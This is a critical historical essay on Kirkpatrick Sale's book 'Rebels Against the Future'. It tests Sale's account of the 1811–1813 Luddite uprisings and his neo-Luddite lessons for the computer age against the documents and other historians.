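# Kirkpatrick Sale's "Rebels Against the Future" (1995): the Luddites as a model for resisting technology

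## The book and its account of the uprisings of 1811–1813

Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) is a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who from 1811 broke machines in the name of an invented leader, General Ned Ludd. Its subtitle is *The Luddites and Their War on the Industrial Revolution: Lessons for the Computer Age*, and Sale wrote the book to draw those lessons. He wrote as a neo-Luddite, one of a loose group of writers and activists who adopted the name around 1990 to describe their opposition to computers and other modern technology.

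Sale, an American born in 1937, worked as a journalist before he wrote books. He had already written a history of the student radicals of the 1960s, *Human Scale*, which argued for small communities and local power, and a hostile account of Columbus. When Chepesiuk interviewed him for *The Sun* magazine, he was a contributing editor of *The Nation*, a left-wing weekly, and had helped found the New York Green Party. He told the environmental journalist David Kupfer in *An Interview with Kirkpatrick Sale* (1996) that he admired tribal life because it was "small-scale and communitarian and nature-based".

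In the same interview, Sale said he came to the Luddites after deciding that the industrial system was the problem and going back to its beginnings to see whether anyone had objected. He also told Kupfer that almost nobody before him had studied the Luddites in a positive light. This overlooks the English historian E. P. Thompson (1963), who had defended them at length in a chapter of his famous book *The Making of the English Working Class*. French publishers later reissued the chapter as *Une armée de justiciers*. Phil Shannon, reviewing Sale in *The short inspiring reign of King Ludd* (1996), thought that Sale kept close to Thompson's lessons.

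Addison-Wesley published the book in May 1995. It has 320 pages, including notes and index, and most of it is history. Kirkus Reviews said the last third was about the present, while Ray Reece, a Texas activist who reviewed the book for the journal *The Trumpeter*, counted 75 pages on the present, which is closer to a quarter. In the opening sentence, Sale declares his "affinity" for the Luddites' ideas and passions, above all their sense that a world under industrial technology does more harm than good to "human happiness and survival".

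### England before the factories

Sale begins with what the Luddites stood to lose. In his account, whole families in the textile villages of Nottinghamshire, Lancashire and Yorkshire worked together at home, singing and gossiping as they combed, spun and wove. In good times a household could save a shilling or two, and in slack times "there was always a garden and a few animals to fall back on". Neighbours helped each other "over the back fence". Custom required honesty and fairness in the workshop and the market, and villagers abhorred anything that upset it, including technologies from outside. Sale thinks this way of life had been stable for three or four centuries.

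As Reece reports, Sale grants that the cottage weaver often worked in damp, crowded rooms and depended on merchants for supplies and sales, that patriarchy was the norm and that children started work early. But he still draws a stark contrast with what followed. In a later retelling, *The Achievements of 'General Ludd'* (1999), he compares two old descriptions of Lancashire. In the first, from around 1780, weavers live in clean cottages with gardens, mahogany clocks and handsome tea services. In the second, from around 1814, hundreds of factories five or six storeys high blacken Manchester with smoke, and one adult with two children tends 600 spindles. Sale places the steam engine and the enclosure movement between the two dates. By his figure, enclosure took some 12 million acres of common land into private hands from 1770 on.

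### The trades and the machines

Three groups of workers took Ludd's name, and each feared a different machine. The historian Adrian Randall discusses them region by region in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006).

In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring Midland counties the trade was stocking knitting. The knitters, or stockingers, worked on the stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine. Most rented their frames by the week, owing rent even when they had no work, and knitted at piece rates for merchants known as hosiers. A proper stocking came off the frame fully shaped. A wider frame, which the trade had long used without dispute for other goods, produced a flat sheet of fabric, and some hosiers had begun to have stockings cut from the sheet and sewn up at the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap and, in the knitters' view, shoddy, and women and apprentices could make them with little training.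 Sale puts the wide frame's output at six times that of an ordinary one. The knitters also believed that cut-ups were illegal, because a charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods. Kevin Binfield, editor of *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), adds a second grievance, the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

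The Yorkshire Luddites were mainly croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth. They raised its surface and then sheared it smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. Sale reckons that one shearing frame replaced four or five men. For years the croppers had used old statutes restricting the gig mill to fight it, but Parliament repealed those statutes in 1809. After that, Randall writes, they faced a machine that would destroy their trade.

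In Lancashire and Cheshire the target was the power loom, which competed with cotton weavers working by hand. Inventors had been trying to make it profitable since the 1780s, and by 1811 they had succeeded for coarse calico. It was still rare when weavers attacked it in 1812, and its main effect on them came later. Sale's figures, which Reece quotes, are about 2,400 steam looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and more than 100,000 a decade later.

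All three trades were in a slump. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and from 1807 it blockaded ports under French control through decrees called the Orders in Council. The blockade angered the United States, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809 and cut off a large market for Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool. Then the harvests of 1810 and 1811 failed, and food prices rose as wages fell.

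### The uprising as Sale tells it

In Sale's account, a small band gathered on the night of 4 November 1811 at Bulwell, a village four miles north of Nottingham. The men blackened their faces or pulled up scarves, counted off in military style, marched to the house of a master named Hollingsworth and broke half a dozen frames. When they returned six nights later, Hollingsworth had armed guards, and a shot killed a young weaver, John Westley, who reportedly urged his "brave fellows" on as he died. The others carried his body to a wood, came back, broke down the door, smashed the frames and burned the house. Within days about a thousand people had marched on the town of Sutton and destroyed between 37 and 70 machines. *The Luddites War on Industry* (1997), from the radical ecologist journal Do or Die, reprints long stretches of this narrative, which show how Sale builds scenes, with weather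 and dialogue, from newspaper and official reports.

Sale calls the Bulwell raid the first by men who claimed to follow General Ludd. Binfield puts the beginning eight months earlier. In February 1811 knitters had been quietly removing the jack wires from wide frames, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at the village of Arnold smashed about fifty frames by Randall's account, and on Binfield's reading the name Ludd was already in use. The earlier date matters a little for Sale's story because the spring attacks got results. Within weeks a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the November raids followed the failure of that agreement. Randall shows that the knitters bargained throughout the winter, making public addresses to the hosiers while frames were still being broken.

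The Luddites sent letters ahead of many raids. One from March 1812 warned a Mr Smith near Huddersfield to pull down his "detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week or expect at least 300 men. It was signed "Ned Ludd Clerk", for the General of the Army of Redressers. For Sale, the letter's phrase about machinery "hurtful to Commonality" sums up the whole of Luddism.

The government responded with soldiers and a new law. Frame breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony. A bill of February 1812 proposed to make it a hanging offence. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, asking whether there was not "blood enough in your penal code". He also mocked the troops for marching from village to village and arriving only in time to collect the broken pieces. The bill became law in March, and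 Sale saw it as a statement that "machines are more important than men". The March court tried the Nottinghamshire prisoners under the older act because the new one came too late to apply to them. Sale counts seven men transported, while Randall counts five.

By then the raids around Nottingham had nearly stopped, and Ludd's name had spread north. In Yorkshire, Sale counts a factory burned in January, three workshops attacked in February, and a dozen workshops and two factories attacked in March. In Lancashire and Cheshire the worst month was April, when crowds attacked ten factories and destroyed two of them. These crowds were far larger than those in the Midlands, and their attacks often overlapped with food riots. At Stockport two men in women's clothes, calling themselves General Ludd's wives, led a crowd against a steam-loom factory. At Westhoughton, near Bolton, the attackers waited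 until a troop of soldiers had left and then burned a mill with about 170 looms.

Sale opens his narrative with the attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, half an hour after midnight on the night of 11 April 1812. The owner, William Cartwright, had fortified the building with stone breastworks at the windows and had soldiers sleeping inside. Some 120 men by Sale's count, or about 150 according to The Victorian Web, attacked the doors with hammers and axes under steady fire but failed to get in. A week later someone shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. On 28 April four men ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, who had allegedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

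Sale treats Horsfall's murder as the turning point. While the Luddites attacked machines, their neighbours protected them, and no reward persuaded anyone to name them. After the murder, he argues, people became less willing to keep silent. The remaining bands went from house to house seizing guns, and stole lead for bullets. Officials wrote to London of open rebellion, but Sale calls this phase "the dying twitch" of the movement. A parliamentary bill to regulate the stocking trade, the knitters' last legal hope, failed in the Lords in July. In October the authorities finally got testimony against Horsfall's killers, and Sale's account of the uprisings ends with the trials at York in January 1813.

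### How far the figures hold

Sale gives the rebellion fifteen months, or fourteen in the 1999 article. Either is fair for the span from Bulwell to the York gallows.

Sale puts the number of troops at 14,400 by 1 May 1812. The month-by-month chronology in his book, which the French edition of Thompson's book reprints, lists 6,900 soldiers in Lancashire and Cheshire and 4,000 in Yorkshire, so the remaining 3,500 would be the force already around Nottingham. Thompson gave a figure of 12,000, and EBSCO's reference article on the rising gives about 13,000. Sale's figure is the highest of the three but is of the right order of magnitude.

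Sale's estimate of the damage, something over £100,000, is harder to confirm. The Victorian Web values the thousand or so frames broken in the Midlands up to February 1812 at between £6,000 and £10,000. Randall gives just over £6,000 for Westhoughton and £700 for a large mill near Wakefield. Together these come to less than £17,000. They leave out many workshops, several Lancashire factories and at least one mansion, so the true total was certainly higher, but these sources give no figures that would bring it near £100,000. Sale also uses a larger figure, £1.5 million, inconsistently. In the 1999 article it is the whole cost of the rising, including soldiers' pay and idle factories, but in a 1996 speech, which a magazine printed under the misspelt title *The Lubbites*, he calls it "damage".

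Counts of deaths in the fighting vary even more. The book's chronology lists fifteen Luddites killed: one in Nottinghamshire, ten in Lancashire and four in Yorkshire. In the speech, Sale says three dozen were shot dead, and Shannon's summary of the book gives up to forty. The gap comes mainly from an assault on a mill at Middleton, near Manchester, where Sale thinks that at least ten and "more probably 30" died. Randall records five deaths there and two at Rawfolds, where Sale counts at least four. James McKusick's review *Steven E. Jones. Against Technology* (2007) also gives four at Rawfolds, two killed on the spot and two mortally wounded.

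Sale undercounts the hangings. Kirkus Reviews and Reece both report fourteen executions in January 1813, and Sale's chronology gives the same number under December. But on 8 January the authorities at York hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith for the murder of Horsfall, as Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013) recounts. The fourteen died on 16 January, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds, according to Executed Today's *1813*. That makes seventeen, which is also the figure the local historian Sykes gives, out of 66 people tried, in the preface to his novel about the rising. Sale's count omits the three men hanged for Horsfall's murder, which he treats as the turning point. His date is also wrong, since the official *Report of proceedings under commissions of oyer & terminer and gaol delivery* covers sittings from 2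 to 12 January. He records ten more hangings in Lancashire and Cheshire, so his total of 24 for the whole rising should be 27.

His total for transportation does not add up either. He gives 37 in the speech, but his own regional figures come to 51: seven from Nottinghamshire, 38 from Lancashire and Cheshire, and six from Yorkshire.

### After January 1813

Other scholars end Luddism later than 1813. Binfield dates it from March 1811 to April 1817, and McKusick, following the literary scholar Steven Jones, from 1811 to 1816. Frame breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816. On 28 June 1816 Luddites broke into Heathcote and Boden's mill at Loughborough, in Leicestershire, and destroyed 53 frames worth £6,000, about as much as the burning of Westhoughton had cost. The Victorian Web records six executions for the attack. Do or Die applies the name to events as late as June 1817,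 when a government agent known as Oliver drew some two hundred people from Pentrich, in Derbyshire, into a hopeless march on London. The march was a political rising that few would call machine breaking.

The earlier end date suits Sale's account of why the Luddites lost. In the 1999 article, he writes that the movement ended with the executions at York, crushed by a state that had sided with the manufacturers. Repression certainly contributed, but Thompson names the repeal of the Orders in Council and the quick recovery of trade ahead of the soldiers and the hangings, and Binfield adds cheaper food and some concessions on wages and machines. The revival of 1816 fits their explanation better than Sale's, because it came three years after the executions and followed another bad harvest and slump.

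## What the Luddites opposed: the documents and the historians

Sale makes three claims about what the Luddites wanted, and he tends not to distinguish them. The first is that they did not oppose machinery in general. The second is that they targeted the machines that damaged their communities, by which he means more than lost wages. The third and boldest is that they were fighting industrial society itself. Gorman (1995), reviewing the book for the *Industrial Worker*, quotes Sale's version of the third claim, that they rebelled against "the future that was being assigned to them by the new political economy". Gorman found the book's title slightly misleading because the Luddites rebelled against one particular future, for which they had never voted.

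Knowing which machines the Luddites broke is enough to test whether they spared most machinery. Their own words are needed to establish what they considered harmful. The claim about industrial society requires more evidence, because a man can have good reasons to smash a frame in his own village without having any view of the industrial system.

### The letter to Mr Smith

Sale's phrase about machinery "hurtful to Commonality" comes from a single source, the March 1812 letter to Mr Smith, owner of shearing frames at Hill End in Yorkshire. The writer sets Smith a deadline, threatens to burn his buildings and boasts of 2,782 sworn men in Huddersfield alone. He also blames the Prince Regent for keeping a hated ministry in office, hopes for help from the French emperor and looks forward to a republic. Near the end, he sets two conditions for disarming: the Commons must outlaw machinery "hurtful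 to Commonality", and it must repeal the law that made frame breaking a hanging offence.

The wording is good evidence that this writer objected to some machinery but not all of it. It is weaker evidence for Sale's idea of community, because "commonality" was another form of "commonalty", which usually meant the common people as distinct from the gentry. That sense suits a letter in favour of a republic. A machine could hurt the common people by taking their livelihoods, whatever it did to village custom. The writer also demanded a law to replace the protection that the croppers had lost in 1809.

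One anonymous cropper, or cropper's friend, cannot speak for the knitters of Nottingham or the weavers of Lancashire. Binfield found sometimes conflicting tendencies in the texts he collected for *Writings of the Luddites*: appeals to centuries-old statutes, a wish to bargain with manufacturers, showy legal language and calls to overthrow the king. These tendencies vary by region and trade, so Sale's claims need to be tested separately in each region.

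### The Midlands

Sale's account is best supported in the Midlands, where the Luddites worked machines for a living. In a letter of 6 February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*, a Nottingham magistrate worried that removing frames from the villages would leave country people "without the means of work". He added that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been unemployed before the troubles began. In the knitters' own song, "General Ludd's Triumph", the General's wrath is "entirely confined to wide frames / And to those that old prices abate", where the second line refers to employers.

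In *The machine breakers*, the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) used cases like this to explain machine breaking more generally as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages, had no strike fund and could not easily stop others from taking their work, but no one could earn money from a broken frame. Hobsbawm cites an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham about a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of Ray's men owned their frames, so they could withhold their labour. Other hosiers controlled their men by renting them frames, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was still the most effective weapon against those hosiers.

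Hobsbawm concluded that the Midland Luddites attacked machinery "whether new or old" to win concessions, and that their movement was not directed at new machinery. This strongly supports Sale's claim that they did not hate machines, but it weakens his account of which ones they chose. If they broke frames to put pressure on employers in a wage dispute, the frames did not have to be hurtful in themselves. Both motives were probably present in Nottinghamshire, since the knitters did object to the wide frame in particular.

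Their public declarations also contain a theory of their rights, which Binfield, in his introduction to the texts, traces to the charter that Charles II granted to the Company of Framework Knitters in 1663. The Company could search workshops, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold bad work. These powers still had some force in 1808, when King's Bench found for the Company in its case against one William Payne, who had gone into business without first becoming a freeman. Luddite declarations of November 1811 and January 1812 use the language of the courts, including judgments, damages and forfeitures. In the January text, the writer treats the charter as able to override an Act of Parliament.

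Here a community was defending its rules against a practice that broke them, much as Sale says, but the community was a national trade. The charter had come from London with the industry, and one of its purposes was to stop foreigners from acquiring English frames and English knitters. As Binfield describes them, the knitters moved from place to place within the new industrial economy and carried the charter with them. They wanted the country to recognize their regulated place in that economy, which is hard to interpret as a revolt against industrial society.

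### Yorkshire

The croppers, who finished cloth, broke the two machines that replaced them and had little reason to break others. Hobsbawm distinguishes this kind of machine-breaking from the kind in the Midlands, and says the croppers were the most stubborn at it because they were few, skilled and well organized. The phrase "machinery hurtful to commonality" describes their targets exactly, if a group of well-placed craftsmen counts as the commonality.

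The Yorkshire croppers also went furthest in politics. Early in 1812 a leaflet circulated in Yorkshire in General Ludd's name. It called on "all Croppers, Weavers &c & Public at large" to come forward with arms, shake off the yoke of "a Silly Old Man, and his Son more silly" (George III and the Regent), and bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants". Binfield suggests that the knitters' charter may have kept them moderate, and that the croppers, who had only the repealed statute on gig mills, had less reason to accept the existing order. He admits that the charter's influence would be hard to prove.

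If any Luddites rebelled against a whole society, these did, but they attacked a society of king, ministers and nobles. The leaflet's author proposed a new government, and nothing in his programme would have stopped a republic from having factories.

It is unclear how many Yorkshire Luddites meant what they said. In a statement reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, an informer recalled visiting Richard Howell near Barnsley in June 1812 to collect a debt. Howell offered to show him a Luddite, and brought a written copy of the Luddite oath the following night. The informer also described delegates and arms, but informers had reasons to exaggerate. In *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, Earl Fitzwilliam told the Home Secretary on 25 July that there were certainly "combinations for mischievous purposes", but that the country was not in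 the alarming state people supposed.

A letter written the next day, *William Keeling, Huddersfield, to Samuel Whitbread II*, suggests that hunger was not the Luddites' only motive either. Keeling had heard that they would carry on even if the cost of living fell. This was hearsay, but he was close to the events, since raiders had just shot his parish clerk, whom they accused of betraying them.

### Lancashire and the spinning jenny

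In Lancashire it is hard to tell what a crowd was attacking. There were food riots, and the raids there became tied to efforts to build trade unions and reform Parliament. Binfield found papers showing that Luddites there also acted to defend the spinning trade, which earlier historians had missed. A Manchester handbill of March 1812, also held by The National Archives, suggests how wide the quarrel was. Its author defends machinery to one trade after another. He argues that steam engines save the food that horses would eat, and that canal diggers have work because machines make goods cheap enough to carry to other markets. He says spinners and weavers have least cause to complain, since machinery employs four times as many of them as before. He also mentions colliers among the rioters, though looms did not threaten their jobs.

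His point about numbers was fair for the weavers, and it creates a difficulty for Sale. Rule (1986), in *The Labouring Classes in Early Industrial England, 1750-1850*, explains that factories mechanized spinning about half a generation before weaving. The mills produced cheap yarn in large quantities, and the number of handloom weavers rose to weave it. They prospered briefly before the trade became overcrowded and the power loom ended it. Sale's clean weavers' cottages of about 1780 belong near the start of that boom. A good part of the community that the power loom threatened was therefore only one or two generations old, a product of the early Industrial Revolution rather than a survivor of three or four stable centuries.

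Sale's example of a machine that working people readily adopted is the spinning jenny, a hand-turned device that spun several threads at once, but this is wrong as stated. Lancashire crowds attacked the new spinning machines in 1768 and again at the end of the 1770s, and Binfield includes jennies among the machines that workers broke from time to time in the years before Ludd. The details of the later riots, however, support Sale's argument better than his version does. Hobsbawm reports that the rioters of 1778–80 spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a household could use, and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. No Luddite text distinguishes so clearly between tolerable and harmful machines. Hobsbawm warned against reading too much into this, because these men were still far from understanding the economic system that was coming.

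### Three historians

Sale can take something from each of the main historians of machine breaking, though not the same thing from each.

Hobsbawm offers Sale more than the bargaining argument. He argues that workers facing a new machine cared about employment and their customary standard of life, which included freedom and dignity as well as wages. They resisted any threat to these, and above all "the whole change in the social relations of production". Small masters and shopkeepers often sympathized with them. Hobsbawm thinks these small owners dreamed of a small-scale society of modest owners and comfortable wage-earners, without great differences of wealth, though he calls this ideal unrealizable. The merchants and woollen manufacturers of Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. This wider opposition is the best support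 for Sale's belief that whole communities, and not only displaced workers, felt the harm.

Thompson comes closest to Sale's boldest claim. His Luddite chapter places the rising in the period when Parliament was repealing the old laws that protected the trades and imposing laissez-faire, the doctrine that the state should leave wages and methods of work to the market. He argues that working people objected to this on moral grounds and that some of them drew revolutionary conclusions. Sale calls the same enemy the "new political economy." In his preface, Thompson even credits the losers of the period with "hostility to the new industrialism" and communitarian ideals. But he grants that the hostility may have been backward-looking and the ideals fantasies, whereas Sale is much surer that the ideals described a real past.

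In the preface, Thompson also complains of historians who ransack the period for forerunners and read it "in the light of subsequent preoccupations". He had in mind people looking for the ancestors of the welfare state, but Sale runs the same risk in looking for the ancestors of the environmental movement. But Thompson also hoped to find in lost causes "insights into social evils which we have yet to cure", and Sale could fairly say that he was doing the same.

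Malcolm Thomis's *The Luddites* (1970) was the first major study of the Luddites alone, and much of it contradicts Thompson. Thomis argues that low wages mattered more than machinery, and that machines were mostly a convenient target. He describes a movement of separate villages, each with its own grievances. Thompson took oaths and travelling delegates as signs of a wider and possibly revolutionary organization, but Thomis considers them marginal. Thomis therefore agrees with Sale that the Luddites did not hate machines, but his account supports almost none of Sale's other claims. It also makes it harder to understand why the government sent so many soldiers.

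### Mokyr's review

No review of Sale's book in a history journal has turned up. The nearest thing to a specialist's verdict comes from Binfield, who describes the book in his guide to further reading as reinterpreting Luddism "as a general resistance to technology". He marks it "cautiously recommended", but Thompson and Thomis as indispensable. Binfield thinks it is wrong to use the word Luddism outside its historical setting, which would rule out Sale's whole project. Later research has continued to examine particular places closely. Matthew Roberts, for example, has used the West Riding to test Thompson's idea that some Luddites may have been antinomians, believers who held that grace freed them from the moral law.

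The fullest criticism from a professional historian is *Man Vs. Machine*, which Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, published in a libertarian magazine. Thirty years later the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave him half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress".

Mokyr divides the opponents of technology into victims and ideologues. He argues that almost every invention leaves somebody worse off, and that people whose skills are losing their value behave rationally when they try to stop it, by legislation or violence. Ideologues have little to lose from an invention themselves, but object because they dislike change, mistrust technology or will not accept even small risks from it. Mokyr counts the Luddites as victims and Sale as an ideologue, and his main charge is that Sale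 attributes his own ideas to them. He finds no evidence of "an explicit ideology" in Sale's record of the riots, only "frightened and destitute men" with local grievances, driven to desperation by bad harvests, war and competition they could not beat. They detested the Prince Regent, but "so did everyone else". Mokyr concludes that the Luddites and today's technophobes have nothing in common. McKusick, summarizing Steven Jones, sees a "vast historical gulf" between them but allows some continuity of belief.

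Mokyr writes that the Luddites sincerely believed the machines had made them poor, and that breaking them was "not an irrational response" in the circumstances. He also thinks the riots slowed the modernization of the trade in Nottinghamshire. Sale notes that stocking-making became one of the most backward industries in the country, and Mokyr asks whether Sale considers that a good result. That is a fair question for anyone who counts the delay as a success. But Mokyr's view that the riots delayed modernization is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the review that the Luddites were "little more than a historical hiccup". Hobsbawm gives other examples of delay, including the farm labourers' revolt of 1830, after which threshing machines never returned on the old scale.

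Mokyr goes too far on ideology. The knitters' declarations set out who had the right to regulate their trade and on what authority, and the Yorkshire leaflet called for the overthrow of the government. A man could want his wages back and also believe that the law owed him protection, but Mokyr's two categories don't allow for both. Thompson's evidence on ideology is better, though it is weaker where it depends on informers' stories of a connected conspiracy, which Thomis and Fitzwilliam give good reasons to doubt. Mokyr is largely right on the point that matters most to Sale. The knitters wanted their old regulations enforced and the Yorkshire republicans wanted to be rid of the king and his ministers, but neither group wrote against industry as a way of life.

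Mokyr next dismisses Sale's picture of village life before the factories as "cloud-cuckoo land". He argues that if neighbours had really looked after each other, the English poor would not have depended on parish relief under the poor laws long before the Industrial Revolution. He also cites Lynne Kiesling's finding that Lancashire cotton workers in the 1860s did all they could to support relatives and neighbours in need. Rule, too, rejects any simple pre-industrial golden age, and agrees with the historian Dorothy George that home industry already had many of the evils people later blamed on factories.

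Kiesling's finding is a problem for Sale's claim that the factory destroyed mutual aid, but it also weakens the argument from the poor laws. Mokyr concludes from it that the old informal safety net, "such as it was", survived the steam engine, which means that it must have existed beforehand. Parish relief and help from neighbours could easily have coexisted, with one taking over where the other ran out. Sale's villages were poorer and less self-sufficient than he describes, but that does not mean he imagined their neighbourliness.

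Mokyr's last historical objection is to Sale's account of the environment. Sale laments the plants and animals that industry destroyed, and suggests that the Luddites reminded the rest of the population of the damage. Mokyr calls this anachronistic "to say the least". People did make such complaints at the time. Thompson quotes a traveller in the Yorkshire Dales in 1792 who was appalled by a new cotton mill at Aysgarth, because its bell and clamour disturbed the valley and it had drawn off half the water from the falls. But the traveller was an aristocrat, and his greatest fear about the mill was that its workers would rebel.

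## The comparison with the computer age and the forecast of collapse

In the last part of his book, Sale argues that the technological change since 1945, above all computers and automation, is a second Industrial Revolution that is doing to much of the world what the first did to the English textile districts. In a 1995 essay for *The Nation* adapted from the book, which Elon University excerpts in its database of predictions, he describes a transformation that is overwhelming communities, institutions and customs before anyone has prepared for it. The several million people whose jobs employers have automated or sent overseas are his modern counterparts to the weavers and croppers. Sale thinks the second revolution is worse than the first. The Sun quotes him on technology that touches "greater populations with greater speed and at greater scale".

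The closest match in Sale's survey for the events of 1812 comes from eastern India and involved coal-loading machines rather than computers. He describes it in his chapter on modern resisters, which The Anarchist Library hosts separately as *The Neo-Luddites*. In the late 1980s the Indian government forced many villagers off common land at Piparwar to open a coal mine. The mine offered few unskilled jobs, and one of them was carrying coal to railway wagons in baskets. When the company mechanized the loading in late 1990, the loaders and some 15,000 supporters stopped work with a ten-day sit-in. The following January, police fired on a crowd, killing one man and wounding six, and within two days someone had disabled the loading machines. Loading machines eventually ran there again, and the loaders never got their work back.

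### The seven lessons

Sale draws seven lessons from the Luddites, which Elon University also reproduces from the *Nation* essay. In plain words, they are:

1. No technology is neutral, and some technologies do harm.
2. Industrialism always brings upheaval. It prizes growth, speed, novelty and power, so the disruption never settles down.
3. Machines are safe only with people who have first served "an apprenticeship to nature", a maxim Sale takes from the English critic Herbert Read.
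4. The nation-state is bound up with industry and will always defend it, so revolt is futile and reform achieves little.
5. People can and must resist the industrial system all the same, on moral grounds.
6. The political task is to start a public argument about industrialism. Of each machine, people should ask what problem it solves, who pays for it, and whether it concentrates power or spreads it.
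7. Resistance needs a philosophy that many people share and that someone has worked out carefully.

Several of these lessons owe little to the Luddites. Sale credits the third to Read and the Romantic poets, and in the seventh he asks for the explicit ideology that Mokyr could not find in the riots. The fourth and fifth are hard to reconcile. If revolt is futile and reform ineffectual, resistance can do little except change people's minds, which is roughly what Sale asks for in the last two.

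The sixth lesson is the most usable, but Sale gives no method for weighing the answers to its questions. A blog post, *A note about Luddism* (2004), summarises the lessons and then attacks commercial wind power, which the writer believes takes away much and gives nothing. Many environmentalists could ask the same questions and support the turbines.

### The case against computers

Sale's lessons rest on a premise he shares with Jerry Mander, a veteran critic of television. Both argue that the aims of a society shape the design of its technologies, and that the design then limits what anyone can do with them, however good their intentions. Mander's example is a nuclear power station, which would be dangerous, expensive and centralizing even if saints ran it. Sale adds that people who use a technology gradually absorb the values of the society that made it.

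The Luddites' treatment of machines gives this premise mixed support. It fits the Lancashire crowds who spared only the small spinning jennies, since a machine's size largely determined who would own it. But it does not fit the wide stocking frame, which knitters accepted until hosiers used it for cut-ups. The knitters objected to how the machine was used, which is secondary under Sale's premise.

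Sale puts his case against computers in a footnote. He mentions pollution, health risks, lost skills and surveillance, but sets them aside for two flaws he considers fatal. The first is that large corporations and bureaucracies developed computers and use them to pursue production, profit and power. Computers help them do this faster each year, which he argues speeds the world towards inequality and environmental collapse, whatever well-meaning people do on the internet. The second is that computers come between people and nature more completely than any other technology. They create virtual worlds and make biotechnology possible, which Sale regards as manufacturing another nature.

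A reader could accept every fact in the first objection and still conclude that different people should control computers. Sale needs the premise about built-in values to rule out this conclusion, but he asserts that premise more than he argues for it.

### The neo-Luddites

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in March 1990, five years before Sale's book. She had just finished a study of people made ill by asbestos, pesticides, radiation, drugs or birth-control devices, and she saw the Luddites as earlier victims of the same kind. She denied that technological development is the key to social progress, argued that all technologies are political, and wanted critics to consider a technology's effects on other living things as well as on people. She called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, biogenetic, electromagnetic, television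 and computer technologies.

Sale arranges the resisters along a spectrum, beginning with people injured by technology, like those in Glendinning's study. Such people had formed about three dozen national groups in the United States, including the Asbestos Victims of America. Next come citizens who campaign against a technology before it hurts them. Among these, the opponents of nuclear power had done best, since nobody had commissioned a new American plant after 1978. Sale thinks they succeeded because they tied reactors to weapons, waste and secretive planning, and could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

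Environmental saboteurs are further along the range. Members of Earth First!, a radical American group, disabled earth-moving machines and drove spikes into trees to keep loggers from sawing them. One 1990 estimate put the damage at $20 million to $30 million a year. Paul Watson's Sea Shepherd society sank two of Iceland's four whaling ships in 1986. Writers and intellectuals are at the far end, including the Kentucky essayist Wendell Berry, who ploughs with horses and writes by daylight with a pencil. Sale admits that Berry's wife then types the manuscript and that his publishers put it through computers.

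The spectrum also includes opponents of the North American trade treaty, French farmers defending their subsidies and the Zapatista rebels in Mexico. As Sale widens it, the people he counts have less to do with machinery. He cites a Russian scholar's guess that 50 to 100 million people had rejected the technocratic outlook, but says he cannot tell whether the guess is valid.

Sale acknowledges that workers losing their jobs to machines are almost absent among those resisting technology. He finds a few cases, such as the *Washington Post* pressmen who damaged their presses in 1975 when computerized typesetting threatened their jobs. The dockers' union, by contrast, accepted shipping containers in return for guaranteed pay, and employers cut the workforce by 90%. Sale finds no concerted machine breaking in the computer age, even among the 6 million people he counts as losing their jobs in the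 "doldrum years" of 1988–93. Most of them, he writes, never found comparable work. A weak economy must account for some of those losses, as the word "doldrum" suggests.

To explain the lack of resistance, Sale cites a 1960 study by the labour economist Clark Kerr and his colleagues. They found that workers tend to resist industrialism only at its start, and only where traditional values are strong and communities intact. Sale expects this to hold for the near future. This admission damages a book meant to offer lessons, because it makes the Luddites a plausible model for Piparwar but a poor one for an American office.

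### Testing the match

The Luddites stood to lose their trades, but Sale concedes that most of the neo-Luddite intellectuals face no immediate threat to their livelihoods. Many of Glendinning's survivors had lost far more than wages, and some were hurt at work, but the cause was exposure to a substance or device rather than competition from a machine.

The targets differ too. Luddites broke machines in their own trades, usually in places they knew. In Sale's survey, most modern machine breakers are environmental saboteurs and pacifists, who attack bulldozers, whaling ships and missiles to protect forests and whales or promote peace. The traditional fishermen who set fire to mechanized trawlers are more like the Luddites, since the trawlers threatened their catch. Most other neo-Luddites, by his account, oppose the corporation that makes the machine without attacking the machine itself.

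An employer or Parliament could have granted much of what the Luddites asked for, including the old prices, enforcement of the charter and an Act against certain machinery, but nobody could grant the new worldview Glendinning wanted. The nearest modern equivalents to the Luddites' demands came from trade unions. Australian telecommunications workers struck against a new computer system in 1977 and won a short moratorium. In 1982 municipal workers in the Danish town of Farum struck for a veto over new technology and lost.

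The state's response fits the parallel best outside the West. Besides the shooting at Piparwar, Sale reports that Indonesian security forces killed four people during protests against a dam in 1993. In the United States, by contrast, a federal task force studied absenteeism, wildcat strikes and sabotage in 1973 and advised employers to give workers more "participation". Contrary to Sale's fourth lesson, the American government even gave way at times. He lists the defeat of a supersonic airliner and of the supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, among the resisters' victories.

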